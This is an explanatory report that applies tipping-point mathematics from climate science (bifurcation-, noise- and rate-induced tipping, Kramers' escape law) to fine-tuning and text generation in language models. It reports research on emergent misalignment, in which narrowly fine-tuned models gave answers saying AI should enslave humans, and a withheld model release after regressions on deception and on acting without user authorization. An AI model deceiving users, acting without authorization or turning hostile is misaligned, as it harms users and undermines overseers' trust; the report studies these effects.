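# Bifurcation-induced and noise-induced tipping in fine-tuned language models

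## Tipping points and how a language model produces behaviour

At a tipping point, a small further change in conditions sets off a large change in a system, which then continues by itself and is often hard to undo. Clear lakes turn murky this way, and climate scientists worry that ocean currents could shut down the same way. Nonlinear dynamics, the mathematics of systems whose response is out of proportion to what acts on them, distinguishes two main causes of tipping. In bifurcation-induced tipping, or B-tipping, a slow change in conditions removes the stable state the system was in. In noise-induced tipping, or N-tipping, conditions stay the same and random disturbance knocks the system out of a state that is still stable.

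Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also change their behaviour abruptly. After a developer trains a model a little further on new examples, its answers to unrelated questions may turn hostile. A model may also give a hundred sensible replies to a question and then a bizarre one. These systems undergo both slow change and random disturbance, since training shifts the numbers inside a model and most chatbots choose their words partly at random. The two tipping mechanisms might therefore apply to language models, but explaining how requires some vocabulary from both fields.

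### A ball in a valley

A ball rolling on hilly ground, with enough friction that it soon comes to rest, illustrates the basic terms. The ball's position is the *state*, the quantity that evolves by itself over time. The shape of the ground depends on a *parameter*, a quantity set from outside that fixes the rule by which the state evolves. Changing the parameter reshapes the ground, so a ball at the same spot rolls differently. A valley floor is an *attractor*, because a ball nudged away from it rolls back. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle of states, but a ball with this much friction cannot show one. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting points from which the ball ends up there, and a hilltop marks the border between two basins. *Noise* is random shaking of the ball.

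The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, uses this picture to show two ways for the ball to change valleys. In one, gradual outside pressure makes the valley shallower until it vanishes, and the ball has to roll into the next valley even if nothing shakes it. The panel's example is a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation as the climate warms. A *bifurcation* is a qualitative change in a system's attractors as a parameter passes a critical value. The one in the picture is a *fold*, in which the valley floor and the hilltop beside it meet and both disappear.

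In noise-induced tipping, the ground keeps its shape, and one large push or several smaller ones in the same direction move the ball over the hill. The panel's example is a series of droughts that kills off the Amazon rainforest.

When the valley flattens slowly and there is little shaking, the ball leaves at about the same parameter value in every run. When the valley doesn't change and only shaking moves the ball, it leaves at a random time, which may be early in one run and very late in another. A valley is *metastable* if it holds the ball for a long time but noise is certain to free it eventually. If a valley has vanished, restoring the old conditions can bring it back while the ball stays where it rolled to, a dependence on history that physicists call *hysteresis*. Pure N-tipping happens without any change in conditions, so there are no old conditions to restore.

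Real cases can combine bifurcation-induced and noise-induced tipping. When a parameter change makes a valley shallower without removing it, a smaller random shove can push the ball out. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, by Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, lists this combination among those that occur in practice. The parameter change may then be the main cause of the tipping, even though a random shove triggered it.

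A third mechanism, rate-induced tipping or R-tipping, occurs when a parameter changes too fast for the state to follow its attractor. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a ball in a valley of a landscape that slides sideways. The ball stays in its valley if the landscape slides slowly, but if it slides fast enough, the hilltop passes under the ball and the ball rolls down the far side, even though no valley has flattened and nothing has shaken the ball.

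### Where the terms come from

Most of this language reached the public through climate science. Lenton's *Tipping points and the Earth's system* credits Henri Poincaré with the concept of a bifurcation, in 1885, and traces the term "tip point" to social science in 1957. Climate researchers adopted the phrase only after Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 bestseller made it popular. According to Abrams and colleagues, ecologists had recognised since the 1970s that an ecosystem such as a shallow lake can have more than one stable state and can move rapidly from one to another. According to *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019), ecologists call a jump to a distant state a "critical transition" and use "regime shift" when the bifurcation is milder.

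The idea that noise could cause tipping has a separate history. In the 1970s the climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann proposed treating the weather as random forcing on the slow parts of the climate, such as the oceans and the ice. Later work on climate tipping points focused more on bifurcations, partly because an approaching bifurcation can give advance warning, and some researchers objected that noise alone was enough to cause tipping. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011; published in a Royal Society journal in 2012) put both mechanisms into one scheme, added rate-dependent tipping, and gave all three their short names. The paper calls a system "open" if its fate depends on outside inputs as well as its present state.

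They also produced each mechanism separately in one model, an equation for the average ocean temperature of a simplified Earth. Ice reflects sunlight, so a colder planet absorbs less heat and cools further. The equation has a stable warm temperature and, below it, an unstable one that corresponds to the hilltop. If the planet cools past the unstable temperature, it freezes over. Slowly dimming the sunlight brought the two temperatures together until both vanished, which is B-tipping at a fold. With constant sunlight and added random forcing, the temperature eventually crossed the unstable value, which is N-tipping. For R-tipping, they changed the parameters that govern reflectivity from one setting to another at different speeds. The temperature recovered at a rate constant of 0.18 per year but ran away at 0.19.

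The type of tipping determines whether the change can be predicted. A system nearing a bifurcation recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, a measurable effect known as *critical slowing down*. N-tipping requires no change in stability beforehand, and Ashwin and colleagues call it intrinsically unpredictable.

They expected the scheme to be useful well outside climate science, in mechanics, ecology, economics and the social sciences. As the term "tipping point" has spread, people have used it more loosely, so Abrams and colleagues reserve it for changes with three properties: feedback that amplifies the change, a threshold, and persistence afterwards. A steep stretch in a graph does not qualify by itself, but for language models it is often all that anyone has measured.

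### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A big model has many billions of them. Machine-learning researchers usually call these numbers parameters, but this report calls them weights to distinguish them from parameters in the dynamical-systems sense, which may be something else.

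The function takes a stretch of text, the *context*, and returns a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example context "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The model computes a score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A standard formula, the softmax, then converts these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

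The program then chooses a token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable one, here "all". *Sampling* draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "that" about one time in twelve. The program appends the chosen token to the context and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete.

Most systems sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and they control the randomness with a number called the *temperature*. The program divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. A low temperature stretches the differences between scores and brings sampling close to greedy decoding, while a high one shrinks the differences until all tokens are almost equally likely. For the toy example, Jurafsky and Martin give these values:

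| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so a random draw has lasting effects. An unlikely word early in a reply affects the probabilities of all later tokens and may change what the rest of the answer says. Sampling is therefore the obvious candidate for noise, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) uses temperature as the strength of that noise.

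Farid distinguishes the "clock" of training, on which the weights change, from the clock of generation, on which they stay fixed. A user's prompt changes only the context and the intermediate results of the calculation, so a model whose tone shifts halfway through a conversation still has the weights it started with.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, so in principle the same weights and context give the same text every time. In practice, *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes that rounding errors and the way the hardware groups requests can make outputs diverge. Still, if a sudden change in behaviour persists under greedy decoding, sampling cannot have caused it.

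Huo and Johnson (2026) rely on this argument in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, but they use "tipping" differently, to mean the moment within a reply when the output turns from acceptable to undesirable content. They point out that this also happens under greedy decoding, where the growing text itself moves the model from one kind of output to the other. At first sight this is neither B-tipping nor N-tipping, because the weights have not changed and greedy decoding involves no random sampling.

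### Fine-tuning and the question it raises

Training changes the weights. At each step the training program takes a batch of example texts, checks how much probability the model gave to the tokens that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Developers first do this on very large collections of text, then on examples of instructions with good responses, and finally use people's preferences between responses to make the model more helpful and less harmful. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Over hundreds of small steps, the weights drift from their starting values, which changes the probabilities of everything the model might write. This drift resembles the slow bending of the ground under the ball, whereas sampling resembles the shaking of the ball.

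Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Many experiments instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an *adapter*. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a grid of weights W becomes W′ = W + γBA, where A and B are two thin grids that together contain far fewer numbers than W, and γ is a constant that scales their effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, the thinnest possible adapter has about three million. In the company's tests, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. To look for thresholds, an experimenter can raise γ gradually from zero, which moves the model along a straight line from its original weights to its fine-tuned ones.

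To follow a fine-tuning run, researchers save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at particular moments, and test each copy afterwards. They cannot see what happens between checkpoints, so if the checkpoints are ten steps apart, a smooth rise that takes eight steps can look like a jump.

Tipping in fine-tuned language models is a pressing concern because of *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans.

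Researchers disagree about how sudden and how uniform the change is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn most of the coding task before any misalignment appears, which suggests a late onset. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, found that the effect was brittle and found no reproducible internal transition that predicted it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in entirely different ways.

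The effects of drift and chance are hard to separate in the 20% figure. Fine-tuning clearly had an effect, since the rate was zero before it. But the fine-tuned model's weights were the same for every question, and four in five answers were not misaligned, so on any question that drew both kinds of answer, random sampling determined which one appeared. The earlier zero is not conclusive either, because a few hundred harmless answers cannot rule out a harmful one in every thousand. A rare reply that was always possible looks like a new behaviour when it first appears. A sudden change in a model's behaviour could therefore mean that the drift of its weights crossed a threshold, or that chance produced a switch that had been possible all along.

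## How a stable state disappears, and how noise drives a system out of one

When a valley has become shallow and a small shove frees the ball in it, both changes contribute to the escape, but the picture alone does not show how much each contributes. Exact definitions help, as does an example simple enough to calculate how long the ball will stay.

### The three definitions

Ashwin and colleagues write an open system as

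dx/dt = f(x, λ(t))

where x is the state, λ is the parameter, and the function f gives the speed and direction in which the state moves. If someone froze λ at its present value, the system would have ordinary attractors. The one that the state is following is its *quasi-static attractor*. As λ changes, this attractor moves, and it may lose its stability or vanish. The three kinds of tipping are then:

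- **B-tipping:** the system changes abruptly or qualitatively because its quasi-static attractor undergoes a bifurcation.
- **N-tipping:** random fluctuations carry the state away from the neighbourhood of its quasi-static attractor.
- **R-tipping:** the quasi-static attractor moves continuously, and the state fails to keep up with it.

Taken literally, the wording for N-tipping covers a ball that is kicked partway up the slope and then rolls back. From here on, N-tipping also requires the state to end up in another basin. Feudel warns in *Rate-induced tipping in ecosystems and climate* that some authors use "noise-induced transition" for a change in the overall probability distribution of states as the noise gets stronger, which differs from a single escape. Feudel also adds a fourth kind of tipping, in which one large shock, rather than a run of small fluctuations, moves the state across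 the border.

Only some bifurcations cause a jump. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (Thompson and Sieber, 2010) sorts bifurcations into safe, explosive and dangerous ones. At a safe bifurcation, a new attractor grows continuously out of the old one, and reversing the parameter retraces the path. At a dangerous one, such as the fold, the current attractor suddenly disappears and the system jumps to a different one, always with hysteresis.

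The climate model in which Ashwin and colleagues produced all three kinds of tipping balances absorbed sunlight against emitted heat:

c dT/dt = μI₀(1 − α)/4 − eσT⁴

Here T is the average ocean temperature, c is the heat capacity of a layer of water 30 metres deep, and I₀ is the strength of sunlight, 1,366 watts per square metre. The factor μ dims or brightens the sun. The planet's reflectivity α falls as T rises. The last term is the heat the planet radiates, with e and σ constant. With the paper's starting values, absorbed sunlight and radiated heat balance at a stable temperature of about 292 kelvin and an unstable one of about 281 kelvin.

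In the B-tipping run, μ fell from 1 by 0.0004 a year. In the N-tipping run, the random forcing had to cool the ocean by about ten degrees against the pull back to 292 kelvin. Sutera had earlier calculated a typical time of 100,000 years for such random switches in this model. That matches the average spacing of warm and cold periods in the climate record but does not explain why they recur so regularly.

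In the R-tipping run, the stable and unstable temperatures both rose as the reflectivity changed, but they never met. By the end, the stable temperature was about 303 kelvin and the unstable one about 294, above the 292 at which the ocean had started. The ocean warms along with the stable temperature if the reflectivity changes slowly, but if it changes fast, the unstable temperature overtakes the ocean's and the ocean freezes. Ritchie and colleagues call a state "basin unstable" if changing a parameter can leave the state's old position outside its new basin, and they note that this guarantees R-tipping for some way of changing the parameter.

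### The fold in a double well

The climate model has only one stable state in the range of interest, so a landscape with two valleys is more useful for following what happens after a jump. A standard one is

dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2D) dW, with V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx.

V(x) is the height of the ground at position x, and −V′(x) is the downhill pull. dW represents random kicks, and D sets their strength. The parameter h tilts the ground, and a positive h lowers the right side and raises the left. At h = 0 there are two equally deep valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hilltop between them at x = 0. Time has no physical unit here, but at h = 0 a ball nudged slightly from the bottom of a valley rolls most of the way back within one unit.

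Without noise (D = 0), the ball can rest wherever the slope is zero, which means

x³ − x = h.

Suppose the ball is in the left valley and h slowly rises. The valley floor moves right and the hilltop moves left. They meet where the curvature of the ground, V″(x) = 3x² − 1, is also zero. On the left side this happens at x = −1/√3, or about −0.577. Putting this value into the equation for the slope gives the tilt at the fold:

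h = −1/(3√3) + 1/√3 = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385.

At this tilt the equation factors into (x + 1/√3)²(x − 2/√3) = 0, so the only other resting place is x = 2/√3, about 1.155. The ball therefore jumps from −0.577 to 1.155, although h has changed by only a tiny amount.

When h drops back below 0.385, the left valley reappears, but the ball stays in the right one, which by symmetry lasts until h = −0.385. There the ball jumps from 0.577 to −1.155. Between the two folds, the ball can rest in either valley at the same tilt, and only the history of h determines which one it occupies. The resulting hysteresis loop is 0.77 wide in h.

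Even without noise, the jump comes slightly after the fold, because the ground there is nearly flat and the ball moves slowly. Bergeot, Berglund and Zogheib (2025), in *The dynamic saddle-node bifurcation with noise on the slow variable*, give the delay as proportional to the two-thirds power of the drift rate. In the double well, if h rises by 0.001 per unit of time, the ball jumps at about h = 0.404. If h rises a hundred times more slowly, the ball jumps at about h = 0.386.

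Because of the same sluggishness, a system can cross a fold briefly and come back without tipping. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017) relates how far a parameter can exceed the fold to how long it can stay there. If h rises past the fold and returns along a smooth arc that peaks 0.01 above it, the ball escapes only if h stays above the fold for more than about 15 units of time. If the peak is four times as high, at 0.04, the limit is half as long. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't prove that a system has tipped, although the ball is certain to leave if h stays beyond the fold.

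Tilting cannot cause R-tipping in this example. As long as h stays between the two folds, the left valley floor is always left of −0.577 and the hilltop is always right of it, so changing the tilt cannot move the hilltop past a ball resting on the valley floor. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek proved in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2016) that in one dimension this property guarantees tracking, however fast the parameter changes.

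R-tipping requires sliding the whole landscape sideways. If it moves left at a constant speed v, an observer moving with it sees the ball pushed to the right with a force v, as if the ground had a tilt of h = v. The ball in the left valley therefore keeps up at speeds below 0.385 and falls behind, over the hilltop, at higher speeds. The calculation is the same as for the fold, but Ashwin and colleagues maintain that this is still R-tipping. The valley stays equally deep throughout, but above the critical speed the ball can no longer follow it.

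### How long noise takes

With noise switched on, the ball can leave a valley that still exists. The average time it takes, when the noise is weak, follows from Kramers' formula:

T ≈ 2π / √(V″(well) · |V″(barrier)|) × exp(ΔV/D).

ΔV is the height of the barrier from the valley floor to the hilltop, and the two curvatures are taken at those two points. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, traces the exponential part to the nineteenth-century chemists van 't Hoff and Arrhenius, who wanted to explain the speed of chemical reactions. Eyring and Kramers later supplied the factor in front. Mathematicians did not fully prove the many-dimensional version until 2004.

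The exponential arises because the ball escapes only after a rare run of kicks in the same direction. Most runs are too short, and the ball rolls back. Each run succeeds with a probability of roughly exp(−ΔV/D), so an escape takes about exp(ΔV/D) runs on average.

At h = 0 the barrier is 0.25 high, and the curvatures are 2 at the valley floor and −1 at the hilltop. For D = 0.005, the factor in front is 2π/√2, or 4.44, and the exponential is e⁵⁰, or 5.2 × 10²¹. The average wait is therefore 2.3 × 10²² units of time. At h = 0.3 the barrier is only 0.0252 high. The factor in front is larger, 8.39, because the ground is flatter, but the exponential has fallen to about 155, and the wait is about 1,300. These are the values for the left valley at four tilts:

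| Tilt h | Valley floor | Hilltop | Barrier height | Average wait at D = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | −0.946 | −0.101 | 0.158 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.2 | −0.879 | −0.209 | 0.082 | 7.4 × 10⁷ |
| 0.3 | −0.786 | −0.339 | 0.025 | 1,300 |

At h = 0.3 the valley still exists, and without noise a ball would stay in it forever. With noise, the change in tilt has shortened the wait before the ball escapes by a factor of about 10¹⁹. The wait is also very sensitive to the noise level. Halving D at h = 0.3 lengthens it from 1,300 to about 200,000.

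For weak noise, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, a result that Berglund credits to Day, so they vary widely around the average of 1,300. About one ball in ten leaves within the first 130 units, and one in twenty is still there after 3,900. The process has no memory, so a ball that has already stayed for 3,900 units will stay another 1,300 on average. Until the final climb begins, its recent movements don't show that it is about to leave.

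In a landscape with many dimensions, the ball usually leaves over the lowest pass, and the height of that pass takes the place of the barrier height. A broader pass shortens the wait, because more routes lead across it.

### Why the barrier shrinks so fast

Near the fold, the barrier height depends on the distance to it in a simple way. Let δ be the amount by which h falls short of 0.385. Close to the meeting point at x = −0.577, with u as the distance from that point, the slope of the ground is approximately

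V′ ≈ δ − √3u².

The slope is zero at u = ±√(δ/√3), so the valley floor and the hilltop are a distance apart that shrinks as the square root of δ. The steepest slope between them, halfway along, is δ itself. The height of a climb is its length times its average slope, so it shrinks as δ^½ × δ, which is δ^(3/2). Adding up the slope exactly gives

ΔV ≈ (4/3) δ^(3/2) / 3^¼ ≈ 1.01 δ^(3/2).

At h = 0.3 this approximation gives 0.0251, compared with the exact value of 0.0252. Even at h = 0, far from the fold, it gives 0.242 instead of 0.25.

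The exponent does not depend on the details of the double well. Dykman, Schwartz and Shapiro, in *Scaling in activated escape of underdamped systems*, explain that close to a fold one slow direction of movement governs the system, and its equation is always the same in suitable units. Experimenters have used the 3/2 power to measure critical currents in superconducting devices called Josephson junctions. Dykman and colleagues also found an exception in some systems with very little friction, where the barrier shrinks in direct proportion to the distance from the fold over part of the approach, before friction becomes dominant close to the fold.

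Halving the distance to the fold thus cuts the barrier to about 35% of its previous height. Because the escape rate depends exponentially on the barrier height, escape can go from practically impossible to likely over a narrow range of the parameter.

Kramers' formula breaks down at the fold. Both curvatures go to zero there, so the factor in front of the exponential grows without limit, and the formula gives an infinite wait where the barrier vanishes. In *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, Berglund and Gentz (2008) derived corrected factors for several kinds of bifurcation at which a curvature vanishes.

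### Drift sets the odds, noise sets the moment

In most real systems the parameter drifts while the noise continues. Thompson and Sieber studied this combination with an equation for a fold whose parameter moves at a constant speed. Their approximation is to work out the escape rate at each value of the parameter as if it were frozen, and then to add up these rates over the time the system spends at each value. If K is the sum of the escape rates over the parameter range covered so far and ε is the drift speed, the probability that the system has already left is

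P = 1 − exp(−K/ε).

They compared the formula with simulations and found it accurate for slow drift. For faster drift the escapes came slightly later than it predicted.

For the double well with D = 0.005 and a tilt h that rises by 0.00001 per unit of time, the formula gives about a tenth of the balls leaving the left valley by h = 0.28, half by 0.30 and nine tenths by 0.31. Almost none are still there when the tilt reaches the fold at 0.385. Without noise, every ball would have stayed until about 0.386. With the noise but the tilt held at h = 0, the chance of an escape in the time the whole ramp takes would have been less than one in 10¹⁷.

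Escape therefore required both drift and noise. The drift raised the probability of escape from negligible to near certain, and the noise determined when each ball left within the band. A hundred runs would show that nearly all the exits fall within a small range of h, which chance at a fixed tilt cannot explain. In a single run, the escape might be mistaken for chance alone, because the left valley still existed when the ball left it.

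A slower drift makes pure B-tipping less likely, because the noise has more time at each tilt to push the ball out before the fold. Bergeot and colleagues cite earlier work that found a critical noise level, which grows as the square root of the drift rate. Below this level the system almost always behaves as if there were no noise, and above it the state is likely to cross the hilltop some time before the fold. In the double well, the outcome therefore depends on the size of D relative to the drift rate. D is 500 times larger in the example, so the ball usually escapes early. *Tipping points near a delayed saddle node bifurcation with periodic forcing* (2014) likewise attributes early or late tipping to the balance of drift rate and noise strength.

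Noise can assist R-tipping in the same way. If the double-well landscape slides left at a speed of 0.3, a ball without noise keeps up with it. The slide acts as a tilt of 0.3, so with noise of D = 0.005 the average wait before the ball escapes is again about 1,300. *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (2022) examined a system with a ramped parameter and weak noise, and compared its escapes with the waiting times expected without the ramp. Noise alone would have taken much longer, so the tipping came from the ramp and the noise acting together.

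The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. The cases above have noise in the state, which tends to make tipping happen earlier. Bergeot and colleagues instead added noise to the drifting parameter and found that the jump came at a slightly higher parameter value on average, so noise in the parameter can delay tipping.

### Three conditions for a clean distinction

In the double well, even a mixed case is easy to describe because the contributions of drift and noise are known exactly. This requires that the state can be distinguished from the parameter, that the parameter drifts slowly compared with the system's recovery, and that the noise is weak compared with the barrier. A language model may meet none of these conditions.

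**State and parameter.** The ball's position is the state, which changes by itself. The tilt h is a parameter, which changes only when something outside the system changes it. Feudel makes the same distinction with a diagram in which disturbances of the state move the system vertically across a fixed landscape, and disturbances of the parameter move it horizontally to a different landscape. If the ball's position also altered the tilt, h would be a second part of the state. The two might then produce a jump together without any outside drift, and it would be unclear whether a parameter had crossed a fold. The classification can depend on the timescale, because a quantity that looks like a fixed parameter over an hour may be a changing part of the state over a year.

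**Slow drift.** The idea of a quasi-static attractor is useful only if the state stays near it. If a valley moves at speed r, a ball in it lags behind the valley floor by roughly r divided by the recovery rate, which in the double well is the curvature V″. This rate is 2 at h = 0 and 0.86 at h = 0.3, and it falls to zero at the fold, so even a slow drift becomes fast relative to recovery just before the fold. Thompson and Sieber also require that all other directions recover much faster than the critical one, so that the system is effectively one-dimensional. Ashwin and colleagues object that there is no general reason for a given system to satisfy these conditions, and that even the drift rate is hard to define independently of the choice of coordinates.

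Kramers' formula assumes weak noise, meaning that the ball spends most of its time near a valley floor and rarely crosses the hilltop. For a landscape with fixed tilt, the long-run probability of finding the ball at x is proportional to exp(−V(x)/D). With h = 0 and D = 0.005, the ball is e⁵⁰ times more likely to be at a valley floor than at the hilltop. If D were 0.25, as large as the barrier, the ratio would be only 2.7. The ball would then wander back and forth across the hilltop, and a single crossing would not be a meaningful tipping event. This assumption can also fail at constant noise as the tilt grows. At h = 0.35 and D = 0.005, the barrier is only about 1.3 times D, and the waiting time from the formula is no longer reliable.

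### The dispute over what counts as tipping

Researchers who agree on this mathematics still disagree about which changes count as tipping. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek wrote that there seemed to be no universally agreed rigorous definition of a tipping point. The usual definition, a type of bifurcation point, leaves out noise-induced and rate-induced transitions. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) still uses it, saying that a system tips when its stable steady state disappears or loses its stability.

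Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, reject "tipping point" as a general framework. The IPCC defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Kopp and colleagues object that the loss of an ice sheet is irreversible but not abrupt on a human timescale, and that the loss of Arctic summer sea ice seems to be neither self-amplifying nor irreversible. In some climate models, they add, the Atlantic circulation collapses in some runs and survives in others under the same greenhouse-gas levels. They consider this consistent with a system that has bifurcations, but not with a critical threshold defined in terms of outside forcing.

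The double well shows a limit of this last argument. Under identical ramps, noisy balls leave at different tilts, and if a suitable ramp stops at h = 0.3, some leave and others stay for a long time. The fold is still at h = 0.385 for all of them. Kopp and colleagues are right that no single level of forcing marks the moment of departure, but a threshold can still exist.

Abrams and colleagues want to keep the term in their stricter sense and use it across disciplines. In June 2026, Börner and Dijkstra proposed in *To tip or not to tip* to define a tipping *event* instead of a tipping point. A tipping event is a persistent nonlinear transition caused by a self-amplifying feedback. The definition does not require a bifurcation, an equilibrium, abruptness or irreversibility. Börner and Dijkstra consider these poor criteria because they are often impossible to observe, and because even a linear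 system, which cannot tip, can show apparent hysteresis if it responds slowly to a fast-changing input.

Applying the definition requires a record of the system's output and of the forcing on it. The observer fits a linear model, in which the output responds in proportion to the forcing, with a lag, and measures how far the model's predictions are from the record. A change counts as tipping only if the model fits before the transition and keeps failing after it, while a refitted version describes the new regime. The new regime must last at least as long as the transition took, and there must be evidence that a feedback inside the system caused the departure.

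Börner and Dijkstra tried the test on a simple equation that can show B-, N- and R-tipping, as well as a brief overshoot of a fold. The gap stayed open in runs that tipped, while in the others it sometimes grew but then closed. They then applied the test to a large climate model. A linear model that fitted the Atlantic circulation under medium emissions was off by more than 5 million cubic metres per second for its weakening under high emissions, and they classified that weakening as tipping.

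A linear model that allowed for oscillations over decades misclassified a second set of climate runs, and only one with oscillations over centuries classified them correctly. In the journal's public review of *To tip or not to tip* (2026), an anonymous referee objected that choosing between these models depended on knowing beforehand which runs had tipped. The referee asked whether the test could classify a case whose answer was unknown, and how to establish the feedback in a complex system whose landscape nobody can draw. Both questions apply to any system that researchers know mainly through its outputs.

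How to classify a ball that leaves the left valley at h = 0.3 depends on the definition. Under the definition in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, it has not tipped, because its old state was still stable. Under Ashwin and colleagues' definition, it underwent N-tipping if the tilt was constant, and tipped through a mixture of mechanisms if the tilt had been rising. Under Börner and Dijkstra's definition, it went through a tipping event in either case, provided that it stays in the right valley long enough, because the slope itself carries it further from where it began once it passes the hilltop.

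## What counts as state, parameter and noise in a language model

If we say a fine-tuned model turned hostile because its weights drifted past a threshold, we also need to say which system has the threshold. The weights may be a parameter whose drift removed a stable kind of text, or a state that left one basin for another. In Ashwin and colleagues' scheme, the analyst picks a small subsystem of a larger system and treats everything else as input, so the type of tipping depends on which subsystem the analyst picked.

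At least three parts of a language model's training and use could be treated as the dynamical system: the loop that generates text, the loop that trains the weights, and the service a company runs for its users.

| System | State | Parameters | Noise | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation loop | The context | Weights, temperature | Random choice of tokens | One token |
| Training loop | The weights | Data mix, learning rate, batch size | Random choice of batches | One weight update |
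| Deployed service | Memory, stored conversations, user data kept for training | Model version, standing instructions, serving software | Which requests arrive, and token sampling | One request |

Farid treats generation and training as separate systems in much the same way. Farid's third system is the passage of a token through the model's layers, which takes between 6 and about 100 steps. Long-run concepts such as an attractor don't apply without changes over so few steps, so the table leaves this system out and adds the service.

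### The generation loop

The context is the state because each new token depends on it and then becomes part of it. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the context has a maximum length and the oldest token drops out once it is full, generation is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The paper's toy model has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a maximum length of three, so it has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts. A real model has vastly more, but still a finite number.

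They proved that such a chain has a single long-run distribution over contexts, which it approaches from any prompt. So with fixed weights and random sampling, a mode of behaviour that looks stable is at most metastable. How long it can last depends heavily on the temperature. The toy chain reached its long-run distribution in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.2 it had not reached it after a million steps.

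The proof requires every token to have a nonzero probability. Farid notes that deployed models often discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and that generation can then get stuck repeating a phrase permanently. In practice, the context also grows with every token, so it never returns to an earlier state. An attractor of the generation loop is therefore a pattern in the most recent tokens, such as a repeated phrase or a steady tone.

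Parameters can include more than weights and temperature. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, varied the strength of a fixed push added to the model's internal calculation. The loop in that study fed back an average over tokens instead of one sampled token. A system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation, also acts as a parameter because the loop never changes it, although it is part of the context.

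### The training loop

In its simplest form, training follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ).

θ stands for the weights and Bₜ for the batch of examples at step t. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts those examples, and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the weights are the state. The common training method Adam also keeps running averages of past values of ∇L, and these belong to the state as well. A checkpoint that contains only the weights does not fully determine how an Adam run would continue.

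If every update used all the examples, the starting point and the settings would fix the whole path. A batch is a random sample, so its ∇L deviates from the average over all examples. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) treats the learning rate divided by the batch size as the effective temperature of this noise. Raising the learning rate, which is a parameter, therefore changes both the rule of motion and the strength of the noise. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a higher learning rate or a smaller batch helps the weights cross barriers.

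*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) rejects the comparison between batch noise and temperature. Batch noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, and it shrinks where ∇L does. The paper tested six training settings, including learning rate and batch size, and none behaved like a true temperature. Random batches may still push the weights out of a valley, which is all N-tipping requires, but Kramers' formula may give the wrong waiting time.

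### The deployed service

A model that answers every request from scratch has no state between requests. A service such as ChatGPT does have state, because it keeps memories about a user, conversations that the user can resume, and ratings that the company may use in later training. A new model version changes a parameter of this system in one step, because the company replaces one set of weights with another.

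Weights can also change without any effect on the service. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, so users never received the weights that training had produced. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become worse on deception and on failing to ask users for authorization. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* confirms that OpenAI withheld it.

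### One event, two kinds of tipping

Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, gives the standard way to connect a system with its drifting parameter. The parameter y gets an equation of its own beside that of the state x:

x′ = f(x, y), y′ = εg(x, y).

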